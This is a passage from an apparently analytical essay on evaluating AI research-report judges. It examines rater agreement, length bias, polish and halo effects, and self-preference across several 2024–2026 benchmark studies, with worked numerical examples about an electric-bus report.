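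The DualGraph figures also leave a real gap in the evidence, because the five raters hardly ever agreed on which scores were wrong. Their 1,270 judgements included 32 objections, spread across 29 different criteria. The paper reports high agreement between raters, with a coefficient of 0.95 on Gwet's AC1, but that statistic can stay high when nearly all verdicts are the same. Fleiss' kappa, calculated from the published counts, is between 0.02 and 0.07. Kappa can be low in such lopsided cases even when raters agree on most verdicts, but here it also reflects how rarely two raters objected to the same score.

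Endorsement studies would be more useful if researchers altered some of the judge's scores and explanations, for example by turning a 4 for insight into an 8, and counted how many of the altered scores raters still endorsed. If raters endorse 97% of the real scores and 90% of the altered ones, their endorsement is weak evidence that the real scores are accurate.

### A high correlation from seven systems

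Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIFESEARCH*, avoided this problem by having annotators rank reports without knowing which system wrote them. The benchmark has 203 everyday and professional research tasks, each with about 20 pass-or-fail criteria. Annotators ranked reports from seven systems on 30 of the tasks, and their ranking of the systems had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with the benchmark's.

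| Rank | People's ranking | Benchmark's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5 |
| 3 | Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro |
| 4 | Kimi-K3 | Kimi-K3 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Hy3 |
| 6 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| 7 | Hy3 | GLM-5.2 |

The study involved 210 reports, but the correlation uses only the seven pairs of ranks in this table. With seven systems, a correlation of 0.89 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.98. The result is good evidence that the benchmark can separate the strongest systems from the weakest, but little evidence that it can rank systems with similar scores. On the full set of 203 tasks, Kimi-K3 scored higher than Doubao and Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than Hy3, but the benchmark's ranks in the table put both pairs in the opposite order.

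The choice of systems probably raised agreement too. LifeSearch tested 12 systems, but the ranking study left out five, including four that scored between 46.9% and 49.7% and would have been among the hardest to rank. The ScholarQA-CS2 results show that leaving out close competitors can raise agreement considerably.

The annotators ranked each report as a whole, considering accuracy, completeness and formatting together. LifeSearch also has criteria for reasoning and analysis, but a single ranking can't show whether those criteria measure reasoning. An accurate and thorough system could rank first both with the annotators and on the benchmark even if the reasoning criteria didn't measure reasoning at all.

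A separate test by Wang and colleagues provides better evidence about the criteria. Two or three experts independently decided whether 20 reports met 402 criteria, with an average kappa of 0.715, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The chosen judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the final verdicts 84.25% of the time. The test also shows that a judge can be consistent without being accurate, since Gemini 3.5 Flash without extended reasoning gave the same verdict in three runs on 99.0% of the criteria but was right only 75.6% of the time. These results suggest that the chosen judge can apply the criteria as written, but it is still unclear whether the criteria for reasoning capture good reasoning.

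### What can readers do with the report?

Ratings can also miss a difference that matters in use. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) studies tools that read the logs of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks in many steps) and write a report on why it fails. Like other research reports, these reports have to explain patterns in a large amount of material. They also have an obvious use, helping an engineer fix the agent.

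The researchers compared their own tool, Insights Generator, with a simpler one, CC Subagents. Twelve experts rated every finding in one report from each tool, 23 findings in all, without knowing which tool produced them. They scored correctness, depth, quality of evidence and how easily an engineer could act on the finding. The averages were 4.25 out of 5 for Insights Generator and 4.22 for CC Subagents. Insights Generator scored 0.17 points higher on depth and 0.14 lower on correctness, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

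The experts also agreed very little, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10. Averaging 12 people's scores helped, but the reliability of the averages was only 0.60. These ratings alone are not a good reason to choose one tool over the other.

In a second experiment, 12 professional software engineers tried to improve an agent that edits spreadsheets. Six were randomly assigned a report from Insights Generator and the other six a report from CC Subagents, and none knew the source of their report. Each engineer had 90 minutes, and the researchers then tested the modified agents on 100 new tasks.

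| Version of the agent | Tasks solved | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 27.0% | – |
| After engineers used the CC Subagents report | 43.2% | 16.2 points |
| After engineers used the Insights Generator report | 57.4% | 30.4 points |

Two reports with almost identical ratings led to very different results. The two groups differed by 14.2 points, a large gap that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016). This may be because the raters saw findings one at a time in a fixed format, while the engineers used the whole report. A report can have strong individual findings and still omit the most important fault or bury it under minor ones.

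The experiment compared only two particular reports, because all six engineers in a group read the same one. Another pair from the same tools might have given a different result. There was also no group without a report, so the gain of 30.4 points includes whatever the engineers would have achieved unaided, which could be a large part of it. In a related automated test on spreadsheet tasks, a coding agent with no report raised the share of tasks solved from a little over 40% to 78%. It reached 79% with reports from CC Subagents and 84% with reports from Insights Generator.

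The result was also much weaker on a harder benchmark of professional tasks. Each group had eight engineers, who had two hours each. Agents from the group with the Insights Generator report solved 20.5% of the tasks, compared with 18.4% for the group with the other report and 19.4% for the unmodified agent. The difference between the groups was about three tasks out of 144 and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). Manglik and colleagues treat such outcomes as the final test of a report's quality. That is reasonable for helpfulness, but outcomes take time to measure and depend on the task and the skill of the people doing it.

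An outcome also doesn't show which quality of the report made the difference. The engineers might have done better because of deeper analysis, clearer writing or one especially useful fact. To test insight in the bus example, researchers could randomly give each councillor one of two versions of the same report, identical except that only one includes the break-even calculation, and then ask them to choose which routes to convert first. If those who read the calculation chose routes that saved the city more money, that would be evidence that the analysis had helped them. If that version had also received a higher insight score, the score would have detected something useful to readers.

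## Do judges reward length?

Longer answers often get higher scores, but this alone doesn't show that judges are biased. A 3,000-word report on electric buses has room for the depot's grid connection, winter range and battery replacement, while a 600-word report probably has to leave something out. A judge may be right to score the longer report higher for richness. Length bias means that length itself raises the score, even when the useful content stays the same.

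### Separating length from content

The most direct test is to make an answer longer without adding anything useful. A researcher could pad the bus report with sentences like "cost is an important consideration for any city" and have the judge score it again. If the score rises, the judge has rewarded length. A second test is to delete useful content, such as the break-even calculation, which should lower the score. This test can't reveal length bias by itself, because a judge that only counted words would also prefer the complete version.

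Researchers can also leave the answers unaltered and either compare only those of similar length or use regression to estimate how scores change with length, controlling for the question and the system. Neither method fully controls for content. If longer reports contain more relevant facts, the regression's estimate of the effect of length can include points that judges gave for those facts.

Another approach measures length bias against known preferences. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of judges that assess answers about images, separates pairs in which the preferred answer is longer from those in which it is shorter. Length bias is the difference in the judge's accuracy between the two groups. If a judge agrees with people on 85% of pairs when they prefer the longer bus report, but on only 60% when they prefer the shorter one, its length bias is 25 percentage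 points. This measure accounts for longer answers often being better, but it can't detect a bias that people share with the judge.

### Padding and cutting short answers

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested both padding and cutting. For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 pairs of answers, each with a base version (64 words on average) and an expanded version (178 words on average) that was supposed to add elaboration but no new facts. For the cutting test, Soumik shortened 25 thorough answers from an average of 485 words to 182. Five judges compared the two versions of each answer and could call a tie.

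The table shows the share of padding pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. A score of 0 means no overall preference, and 1 means the judge always chose the longer answer.

| Judge | Preference for longer answer, simple prompt | Preference for longer answer, detailed prompt | Chose the complete answer over the cut one, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
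| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

Every judge usually preferred the complete answer to the cut one. With the simple prompt, three also clearly preferred longer answers in the padding test, so a judge can notice missing content and still reward length. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers, but its result of −0.12 is a net difference of only six pairs out of 50, which could well be chance.

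The detailed prompt told the judge to reason step by step and score five qualities, including completeness and depth of reasoning. It shifted four of the five judges further towards the longer answer. A rubric therefore does not reliably fix length bias, and one that emphasises completeness might make it worse.

The padding test has some weaknesses. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the attempt to expand the answer produced a shorter text than the original, and Soumik kept these pairs. The scores therefore measure a preference for longer text, which was not always the padded text. Some elaboration may also have been useful, since a 64-word answer can be too brief to follow. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to newer models. (One passage in the paper says that all the judges preferred concise answers, but the corrected figures contradict it.)

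### Longer exam answers with equal marks

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) found no sign that models that wrote longer answers had an advantage. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered 24 open questions from Taiwanese national exams at three levels of reasoning effort. These six configurations then graded all the answers, mostly against official answers or marking criteria.

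Within each question, longer answers tended to get higher marks. The median rank correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74, depending on the judge. But Sonnet and Luna got almost the same average marks (0.875 and 0.868 out of 1), although Sonnet's answers were about 2.3 times as long (roughly 520 characters against 230). Luna's average rose from 0.790 to 0.934 with more reasoning effort, although its answers stayed about the same length.

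Lin concludes that the judges rewarded the criteria an answer covered. An answer that covers more criteria is often both longer and better, so length and score would correlate within each question even if the judges had no length bias. The nearly equal averages are good evidence against a large bonus for length, though a small bonus could have offset slightly weaker answers from Sonnet.

The correlations are harder to explain. Every question had answers from both models, so if longer answers usually scored higher, Sonnet should normally have come out clearly ahead. The blank answer sheet that Lin included to check the bottom of the scale, which got no marks, may explain them. Lin doesn't say whether the correlations include it, but if seven other answers of different lengths all got the same mark, the blank sheet alone would produce a rank correlation of 0.58.

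These results may not carry over to research reports. The exam answers were only a few hundred characters long, which left little room for padding, and 16 of the 24 questions had an official answer. In a separate test on 12 questions, Lin removed both the marking criteria and any official answer. Marks rose by 0.074, and agreement between judges (intraclass correlation) fell to 0.628, compared with 0.888 when they had the official answer without the criteria. Judges of research reports have no official answer, so length may influence them more.

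### Padding and cutting research reports

*RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges reward length in full reports. The researchers used 3,079 Chinese financial reports by professional analysts to work out which questions each type of report usually answers, then turned those questions into yes-or-no checks. Ten AI systems wrote 989 reports, and two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-luna, scored them from 0 to 100 for completeness. The score measures whether the required analysis is present, not whether it is correct.

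Longer reports scored higher with both judges. Doubling a report's length was associated with a score 6.4 points higher with DeepSeek and 4.0 points higher with GPT, based on slopes of 9.2 and 5.7 points per unit of the natural logarithm of length. These differences are large for this benchmark, where the systems ranked third to seventh were within 1.5 points of one another.

Systems that read more web pages for a task also tended to write longer reports (a correlation of 0.44), so some of the extra length probably came from more research. But controlling for the number of pages only reduced DeepSeek's slope from 9.2 to 8.6, which means that reading more pages explains little of the relationship between length and score. Longer reports could still make fuller use of the same pages.

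Wang and colleagues edited 30 reports to test the effect of content. When they deleted every passage that answered a particular question, the average score for that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with DeepSeek as the judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with GPT. Scores for questions that the deleted passages didn't answer changed about as much as when the judges rescored an unedited report. The judges were therefore responding to the missing analysis, not just to the shorter length.

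The researchers also made reports 40% longer, either by adding text from an unrelated kind of report or by repeating paragraphs. The table shows the change in the total score compared with rescoring the original report, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Type of padding | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | +1.1 (−0.9 to 3.2) | +0.8 (−1.4 to 3.0) |
| Repeated paragraphs | +0.5 (−1.3 to 2.5) | 0.0 (−2.1 to 2.1) |

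None of these changes is clearly different from zero. If length alone had caused the original slopes, making answers 40% longer would have raised scores by about 3.1 points with DeepSeek and 1.9 with GPT. The result for repeated paragraphs with DeepSeek rules out a gain that large, but the other three intervals don't. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain DeepSeek's whole slope, though either judge could still reward it slightly.

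The padding was also easy for the judges to disregard. They first matched passages to the questions in the rubric, and text about an unrelated subject would match none of them. The study didn't test padding that sounds relevant but has no substance. Such padding would be harder to disregard, and a system that writes too much is more likely to produce it than paragraphs about the wrong industry.

### Matching reports by length

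Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the longest reports in the *RubricAtlas* study and had the highest average score with both judges. Wang and colleagues used the DeepSeek scores to compare reports on the same task whose lengths differed by no more than 20%. Claude no longer led, winning 52% of its comparisons, behind GLM-5.3 with 60% and Doubao with 54%, though these differences are too uncertain to establish a new order. Claude stayed first when the researchers instead adjusted for length with a regression.

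The two methods can disagree because they use different evidence. Matching leaves out most possible pairs of reports and may compare a long-winded system's shortest reports with its rivals' longest. Regression uses every report, but it assumes the relationship between length and score has the same form throughout. When the methods disagree about the winner, it seems safer to treat the top systems as tied.

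The DeepSeek judge generally gave higher scores than the GPT judge, and the gap was larger for systems that wrote more (a correlation of 0.82 across the ten systems). Both judges scored the same reports, so differences in content alone can't explain this. DeepSeek may have rewarded length more, or it may have been better at finding relevant passages in long reports.

Han and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no correlation between word count and average quality score across 800 reports in *DEER*, and little within most of the 50 tasks. The results may differ because the *DEER* average includes structure and style, which extra text can harm, while *RubricAtlas* only checks whether the required analysis is there. A correlation near zero doesn't rule out length bias, however. If the longest reports were also the most repetitive, a bonus for length could have offset the marks they should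 have lost for repetition.

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu et al.) classifies the errors that judges made on research reports. Only 7.7% involved mistaking length, surface organisation or formatting for quality, while 63.5% involved judging a report on features outside the rubric. Length may therefore be a smaller problem for reports than a judge's failure to follow the rubric.

### Are people less affected by length?

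Human raters may favour longer texts too. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compares how closely human scores and those from Llama 3.1 70B, the model that agreed best with people, followed word counts in three collections of student essays. The average essay length in each collection was between 329 and 428 words.

| Essays | Type of score | Correlation with length: people | Correlation with length: model |
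|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, US school students | One overall score | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS, learners of English | Three separate qualities | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE, learners of English | Six separate qualities | 0.18 | 0.33 |

Kucia and colleagues interpret the first row as a sign that the model avoided a human tendency to confuse length with quality. But the longer essays may have been better, since students with more to say usually write more. The model's lower correlation could also come from random errors. Its best agreement with the human scores on these essays was a weighted kappa of 0.60. If the ordinary correlation was similar and the model's errors were unrelated to length, we would expect its scores to correlate with length at about 0.71 × 0.60, or 0.43, which is close to the actual 0.47.

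Random errors can't explain the ELLIPSE result, because they would lower the model's correlation with length, which was higher than the human one. On these essays, the model gave more weight than people did to length or to something correlated with it. How models compare with people therefore depends on the kind of text and what the rubric asks for.

In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) sorted answers from seven AI models into five groups by length and compared judges' scores with human ratings of correctness and informativeness. On open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers, the judges' scores rose more steeply with length than people's did. On two sets of factual questions, Claude 3.5 also gave higher scores to longer answers. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 gave similar average scores at every length, but their lowest scores were higher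 for long answers, a pattern the human ratings didn't show.

This is better evidence of length bias than a correlation between length and judges' scores alone, because people rated the same kinds of answers and were told to look for both missing details and excessive repetition. The judges' scores might still reflect useful details that the human raters missed. The paper's introduction says that model judges have no significant length bias, but its detailed results and conclusion say that they favour longer answers. ROUGE-L and BERTScore instead fell as answers got longer, so replacing them with a model judge in a benchmark could change which systems benefit from writing more.

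### How length corrections work

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), by Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, introduced an influential way to correct for length when comparing chatbots. It uses regression to estimate how the difference in length between two answers affects the judge's preference. It then predicts how often a system would win if its answers were the same length as its opponent's.

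In a simplified, invented example, a system wins 70% of its comparisons. Its odds of winning are 0.70/0.30, and the natural logarithm of these odds is 0.85. If the regression attributes 0.60 of this to longer answers, 0.25 remains, which corresponds to a length-adjusted win rate of 56%.

A correction for rubric scores can work in a similar way. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, developed one for medical answers. They drew on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of real conversations with clinicians that examined how scores change when models write more or less. Zhao and colleagues asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to 406 clinical cases. The median answer from DeepSeek-V4-Pro grew from 506 characters with the concise prompt to 1,905 with the detailed one. Averaged over both models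 and two types of case, scores rose by about 0.058 out of 1 for every 1,000 extra characters, which gave this formula:

adjusted score = original score − 0.0000575 × (length − reference length)

The reference length is the median for that type of case, which is 1,151 characters for cases that state the clinical question. Suppose a response to such a case has 3,151 characters and scores 0.60. It is 2,000 characters over the reference length, so it loses 0.115 and drops to 0.485. A response with 651 characters and a score of 0.50 gains 0.029 and rises to 0.529. The shorter response now scores higher, despite its lower rubric score. Adjusted scores can't fall below zero, and a response with a safety-critical error gets zero whatever its length.

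Zhao and colleagues applied the formula to ten systems. On cases built from full laboratory reports, the ranking stayed the same. On cases that stated the clinical question, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from 0.453 to 0.407 and Kimi-K3 rose from 0.442 to 0.456, which moved Kimi-K3 into second place. The change in ranking doesn't depend much on the exact size of the correction, because the published scores imply that any slope above roughly 0.01 per 1,000 characters would have put Kimi-K3 ahead, and the four slopes that were averaged ranged from 0.042 to 0.079.

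### When a correction penalises useful content

The slope in this formula doesn't measure length bias, because a model asked for a detailed answer may add facts, reasoning and recommendations as well as words, and some of those additions will meet more criteria. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the slope combines the effects of length and content, and they present the adjusted scores only as a sensitivity check.

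On the bus question, the same formula could penalise an answer for becoming more useful. Suppose a writer adds 1,000 characters about the depot's grid connection and meets a criterion worth 4% of the available points. The original score rises by 0.040, but the correction subtracts 0.058. The corrected score therefore falls by 0.018, even though the addition covers a problem that could stop the city's buses from charging.

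A correction for bias should therefore use a slope from answers that differ in length but not in useful content. In the *RubricAtlas* results with DeepSeek as judge, the slope from ordinary reports would deduct 6.4 points from a report twice as long as another. The best estimate from padding reports with unrelated text is a gain of 1.1 points for 40% more text. This implies a deduction of only about 2.3 points for the same doubling in length, and the gain could be due to chance.

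The right correction also depends on the dimension. A longer answer can deserve a higher richness score because it contains more relevant information, so a general deduction for length would partly cancel what the score is meant to measure. For insightfulness, extra words deserve credit only if they add analysis. A benchmark might also penalize length because readers have limited time, but that would reflect a choice about what readers need, not correct a judge's mistake.

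Rubrics can target padding more precisely with negative criteria for repetition and irrelevant material, as *ResearchRubrics* does. A report on buses would then lose points for explaining the same cost three times, but not for adding a necessary paragraph about the grid connection. The judge still has to recognise padding, so researchers should test these criteria on padded reports, including some with plausible sentences about buses that add nothing.

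## Do judges mistake polish for substance?

A report looks polished when it has fluent sentences, tidy headings, a confident tone and neat citations. Most of this deserves credit for readability, and citations also help readers check claims. Polish becomes a problem when it raises a report's score for insight or helpfulness even though the analysis and advice are no better.

Judges can miss a gap in the reasoning when the sentences are fluent, as in "electric buses save fuel, so the city should replace its whole fleet". A heading such as "Strategic implications" suggests analysis even if the text below it only lists prices. A confident tone can hide doubts that a councillor would need to know about. Citations suggest that someone has checked the figures, but the cited pages may be out of date.

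Researchers can test whether judges mistake polish for substance by changing an answer's polish while keeping its content the same. Tripathi and colleagues did this by making answers more assertive, which often changed the judges' choice. Another test is to damage the content without changing the polish. A judge that rewards substance should then give the answer a lower score.

### Fluent reports with planted faults

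In *DREAM*, published at the ACL conference, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that existing benchmarks suffer from a "Mirage of Synthesis", in which fluent writing and well-matched citations hide errors of fact and reasoning. They damaged the content of reports in three ways and tested RACE and FACT, the two scoring methods of *DeepResearch Bench*, against their own method, DREAM.

For the first test, a research system wrote three reports on each of 20 fast-changing topics, such as the legal status of TikTok in the United States. One report used current information from December 2025. The researchers blocked pages published after the start of January 2025 for another, and after the start of January 2024 for the third. The table shows average scores out of 100.

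| Latest information in the report | RACE comprehensiveness | RACE insight | DREAM coverage of key facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 50.0 | 50.5 | 79.4 |
| January 2025 | 50.0 | 48.8 | 44.8 |
| January 2024 | 44.8 | 41.7 | 22.3 |

RACE largely failed to detect when a report was almost a year out of date. For a report on the current pope, RACE's comprehensiveness score rose from 48.3 to 53.8 when the report predated the 2025 conclave, while DREAM's score fell from 64 to 0. For a report on the planned US Bitcoin reserve, the RACE score rose from 48.3 to 79.2 when the report was out of date.

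The criteria explain the result. For the TikTok question, RACE gave credit for identifying the law behind the ban and explaining the deadline, and a report could do both with an outdated deadline. DREAM's checklist required the current deadline, January 23, 2026. The comparison favoured DREAM by design, because its checklist came from up-to-date sources. Even so, a reader who relied on the outdated report would have had the wrong deadline, which was the one thing the question asked for.

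The second test concerned reasoning. For ten questions, such as how a 10% price cut would affect next month's sales, the researchers produced a sound report and a fluent one with planted flaws, including circular arguments and cherry-picked evidence. The flaws lowered RACE scores by about 9% on average and DREAM's reasoning score by about 40%. Several flawed reports got higher RACE scores than the sound ones.

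The gap between 9% and 40% exists partly because RACE's relative scores compress differences. A fall from 50 to 45.5 is a 9% drop, but it means the judge's underlying score for the report fell by about 17% relative to the reference. This compression doesn't explain why some flawed reports scored higher. With only ten pairs, the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

For the third test, Ben Avraham and colleagues wrote 15 pairs of claims, one true and one false, each with a web page that supported it. One false claim, taken from an old study, was that about 46% of bitcoin transactions are illegal. As the researchers replaced true claims with false ones, DREAM's factuality score fell almost in proportion to the share of false claims. FACT stayed at about 100% because it doesn't check whether the cited page is right. Some of the false claims, such as a flat Earth and a staged moon landing,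 are easier to refute with a web search than a slightly wrong battery price.

These tests show that a judge can overlook serious faults in a fluent report, but the fluency may not be the cause. RACE might also have missed the same faults in clumsy prose, which the researchers didn't test.

### Judges that can look things up

*DREAM* addresses this problem by giving the judge some of the same tools as the system it assesses. Before seeing any report, an AI agent researches the question on the web. It then writes a checklist of key facts and a set of harder questions about the reasoning, each with a plan for checking the answer against outside sources. A language model applies the checklist, and a second agent carries out the plans, starting from 10 points and deducting for gaps, unsupported conclusions and ignored counter-evidence.

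A separate procedure checks facts. A model picks the 30 most important claims in the report and turns each into neutral search queries. To check a claim that inflation has dropped to 2%, for instance, it searches for "current inflation rate", because a search for the claim itself would mostly find pages that repeat it. The model collects evidence for and against each claim and labels the claim as supported, partly supported, contradicted or unverifiable. The score is:

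factuality = (supported + 0.5 × partly supported) / (supported + partly supported + contradicted)

Unverifiable claims don't appear in the formula, so they don't lower the score. A bus report with ten supported claims and twenty confident claims that nobody can check would score 100%. Publishing the share of unverifiable claims next to the score would expose this kind of polish.

On a scale from 0 to 1, people who reviewed the criteria gave the reasoning questions an average of 0.93 when the agent could search the web, 0.84 when it couldn't, and 0.70 when a model wrote them in one step. But Ben Avraham and colleagues did not have experts rate the reports themselves for insight or accuracy. DREAM is clearly more sensitive to the faults they planted, but it is still unknown how well its scores match expert opinion of ordinary reports. It also costs more than a simple judge, and its results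 depend on what the search engine finds.

DREAM evaluated three open-source research systems and found that citation scores were a poor guide to accuracy. Smolagents, which rarely cited a source for its claims, scored 4.8 out of 100 for citations but had the highest factuality score (58.2). LangChain's system had the highest citation score (15.9) and the lowest factuality score (44.6).

### What misled the judges in DeepResearch RewardBench?

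*DeepResearch RewardBench* tested how well models pick the best of several research reports. Liu and colleagues took reports from *DeepResearch Bench* and ResearcherBench and grouped them into 160 pairs, 138 sets of three and 33 sets of four. Reports in the same set answered the same question, differed in length by no more than 10% and had fairly similar scores, which made the choice difficult.

The correct answers came mainly from other model judges, which had scored the reports with each benchmark's own rubric. Three annotators with PhDs or in PhD programmes then ranked the reports independently. They agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion. The researchers discarded sets if the annotators couldn't reach a consensus.

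The table shows the results for four general-purpose models and one reward model, which is a model trained specifically to score answers.

| Model | Better of two | Best of three | Correct order of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 33% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 60% | 33% |
| Kimi-K2 | 88% | 80% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 91% | 31% |
| Qwen3-235B (without extended reasoning) | 81% | 85% | 61% |
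| Llama 3.1 70B reward model | 66% | 70% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 did best on pairs, with 92% accuracy, but it had helped score some of the reports at an early stage, which may have given it an advantage. Its accuracy was much lower on sets of three, which is another reason to treat the 92% with caution. Reordering the reports changed the models' accuracy by up to seven percentage points.

Liu and colleagues then examined 52 wrong judgements by three models on 20 hard cases and sorted them by cause.

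| Type of error | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Judging by features outside the rubric | 63.5% | 33 |
| Mistaking length, organisation or formatting for quality | 7.7% | 4 |
| Overlooking missing or invented sources | 7.7% | 4 |
| Lacking knowledge of the subject | 7.7% | 4 |
| Other (no reasoning given) | 13.5% | 7 |

Polish causes more than 7.7% of errors, because the third row also includes some. In one case, a report on neural networks mentioned a "60.82% power reduction" and an article in *Nature Communications* but had no references. Gemini wrote that the citations might not be real but still preferred the report for being specific, treating an exact-looking number as evidence.

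Polish may have swayed the judges in the largest category too. Its published example is a question about training small language models by trial and error (reinforcement learning) or by having them learn from a larger model (distillation). All three judges preferred a report with recent sources and concrete test results. The rubric gave more weight to explaining why distillation works better, which only the other report did. Fresh citations and precise figures might have impressed the judges, but it is also sensible to value recent evidence. The preferred report had 32 different sources, while the other relied mostly on one older model and a blog.

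Polish could therefore account for 8 to 41 of the 52 errors, or 15% to 79%. Narrowing this range would require sorting the 33 cases in the largest category into those where the judge rewarded presentation and those where it rewarded different content. The judges also appear to have compared the reports without seeing the rubric. If so, "outside the rubric" often means that a judge applied different priorities from the rubric's writers, which is a less serious fault than ignoring instructions.

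In the example for the formatting category, DeepSeek-V3 preferred a report on a web technology because of its diagrams, code samples and clear headings, although the other report cited the official specification. But the preferred report was more than four times as long as the other, which is hard to reconcile with the 10% limit on differences in length.

Judges also had different weaknesses. The researchers had a model classify all the wrong judgements. About 80% of the formatting errors came from DeepSeek-V3, and over 80% of the knowledge errors came from Qwen3. In one knowledge error, Qwen3 misread a Chinese unit and dismissed a film's real box-office record as invented. A panel of different judges could reduce such errors, but it would do little about the largest category of error, which was about equally common with all three judges.

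### The halo effect

Polish can also affect a score indirectly, through the halo effect. A judge that likes a report's prose may give it higher scores for insight and richness than it deserves. This is difficult to prove because good writers are often good analysts, so scores for different dimensions would be correlated even with a perfect judge.

Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, found a way to separate polish from substance. Suppose people have rated many bus reports for insight and readability. A judge that looked only at readability would still give roughly the right insight scores to reports that are both clear and insightful, or both confusing and shallow. It would go wrong on reports that are clear but shallow, or insightful but confusing.

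Their measure, CorrGap, works as follows.

1. For each text, compare its human rating on the target dimension with its average human rating on the other dimensions. Percentile ranks are used, since people may use the scales differently.
2. Among texts with the same rating on the target dimension, put the half with the largest differences in one group and the rest in another. Both groups then have a similar spread of ratings.
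3. Calculate how well the judge's scores correlate with the human ratings in each group.
4. Take the difference between the two correlations.

If a judge's insight scores correlate at 0.50 with human ratings when a report's qualities match and at 0.30 when they don't, CorrGap is 0.20. A judge that scored each dimension independently would have a gap close to zero.

Li and Chaturvedi tested ten models on news summaries, conversations, stories and summaries of reviews. Nearly every combination of model and scoring method had a statistically significant gap on several dimensions. Even GPT-5.4 Mini, which had the best balance of accuracy and independence, had an average gap of 0.15. As a check, they applied CorrGap to a method that splits a summary into single facts and looks each one up in the source, so style has little chance to affect the score. Its gaps of 0.05 to 0.06 were not significant.

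One judge's reasoning shows how writing quality can affect a score meant for content. Llama 3.3 70B was scoring a summary for relevance, meaning whether it contained the important information. It correctly listed some missing details, but also described the summary as "somewhat disjointed", which belongs under coherence.

Trying to solve this by scoring each dimension in a separate prompt gave mixed results. The table shows the average gap for three judges. The last column shows results for DimCheck, a method that removes remarks belonging to other dimensions from the judge's written reasoning and has the judge score the text again.

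| Judge | Dimensions scored separately | All scored at once | Separately, with an instruction to ignore the others | Separately, with DimCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.183 | 0.189 | 0.186 | 0.164 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.161 | 0.152 | 0.163 | 0.142 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.164 | 0.205 | 0.161 | 0.139 |

Separate scoring clearly helped only Qwen3, and telling judges to ignore the other dimensions made almost no difference. DimCheck reduced the gap for all three judges with little effect on accuracy, but most of the gap remained, perhaps because the judge still has the whole text when it gives the new score. Yes-or-no questions reduced the gap on news summaries but increased it on conversations.

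The method assumes that the human ratings are free of the halo effect. Li and Chaturvedi found that annotators agreed about equally in both groups of texts, and took this as a sign that the halo effect did not strongly affect them. But if a pleasant style misled all the annotators in the same way, they would still agree with each other. CorrGap would then understate the problem, since it measures only how much more the judge is affected than people are. The study also tested only texts much shorter than research reports. Leakage could be worse in reports, where a judge has to find a few relevant passages among thousands of words.

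### Do models and people like the same style?

A judge can also differ from people in which kinds of polish it likes. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, measured this with a statistical model that treats a judge's preference as the human preference plus a bonus or penalty for particular features:

judge's preference = a × human preference + b × feature

If b is positive, the judge favors the feature more than people do. The researchers applied the model to six judges, using 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and about 2,780 graded answers from BigGen Bench.

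On Chatbot Arena, all six judges favored bold text more than people did, with b ranging from 0.25 for GPT-4.1 to 0.77 for Llama 3.1 8B. If people like two answers equally and one has one standard deviation more bold text, the odds that GPT-4.1 prefers that answer rise by about 28%, and the odds that Llama does more than double. People gave more credit than the judges did for creative and engaging answers, and for length.

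On BigGen Bench, several model judges rewarded structural elements more than people did, and three of the six gave less credit for writing quality. Models and people may therefore respond to different kinds of polish, with models favoring many headings and bold phrases and people favoring lively, well-made sentences.

These are differences in taste, and the study can't show whose taste is better. Bold text may help a councillor find the recommendation, or it may just decorate a weak argument. The researchers didn't alter any answers, so the judges may have liked something else that tends to appear with bold text. On technical questions, the differences between judges and people were not statistically significant, perhaps because tastes diverge mostly on subjective questions or because the sample was smaller. The judges are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may differ.

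### Favouring their own family

Judges sometimes give higher scores to answers from the same model or a related one. The judge's scores alone can't show bias, because its own answers may really be better. Suppose a judge gives its own bus report 0.95 out of 1 and a rival's 0.90. If people give the same scores, there is no sign of bias, but if they give both reports 0.90, the judge seems to have added 0.05 to its own.

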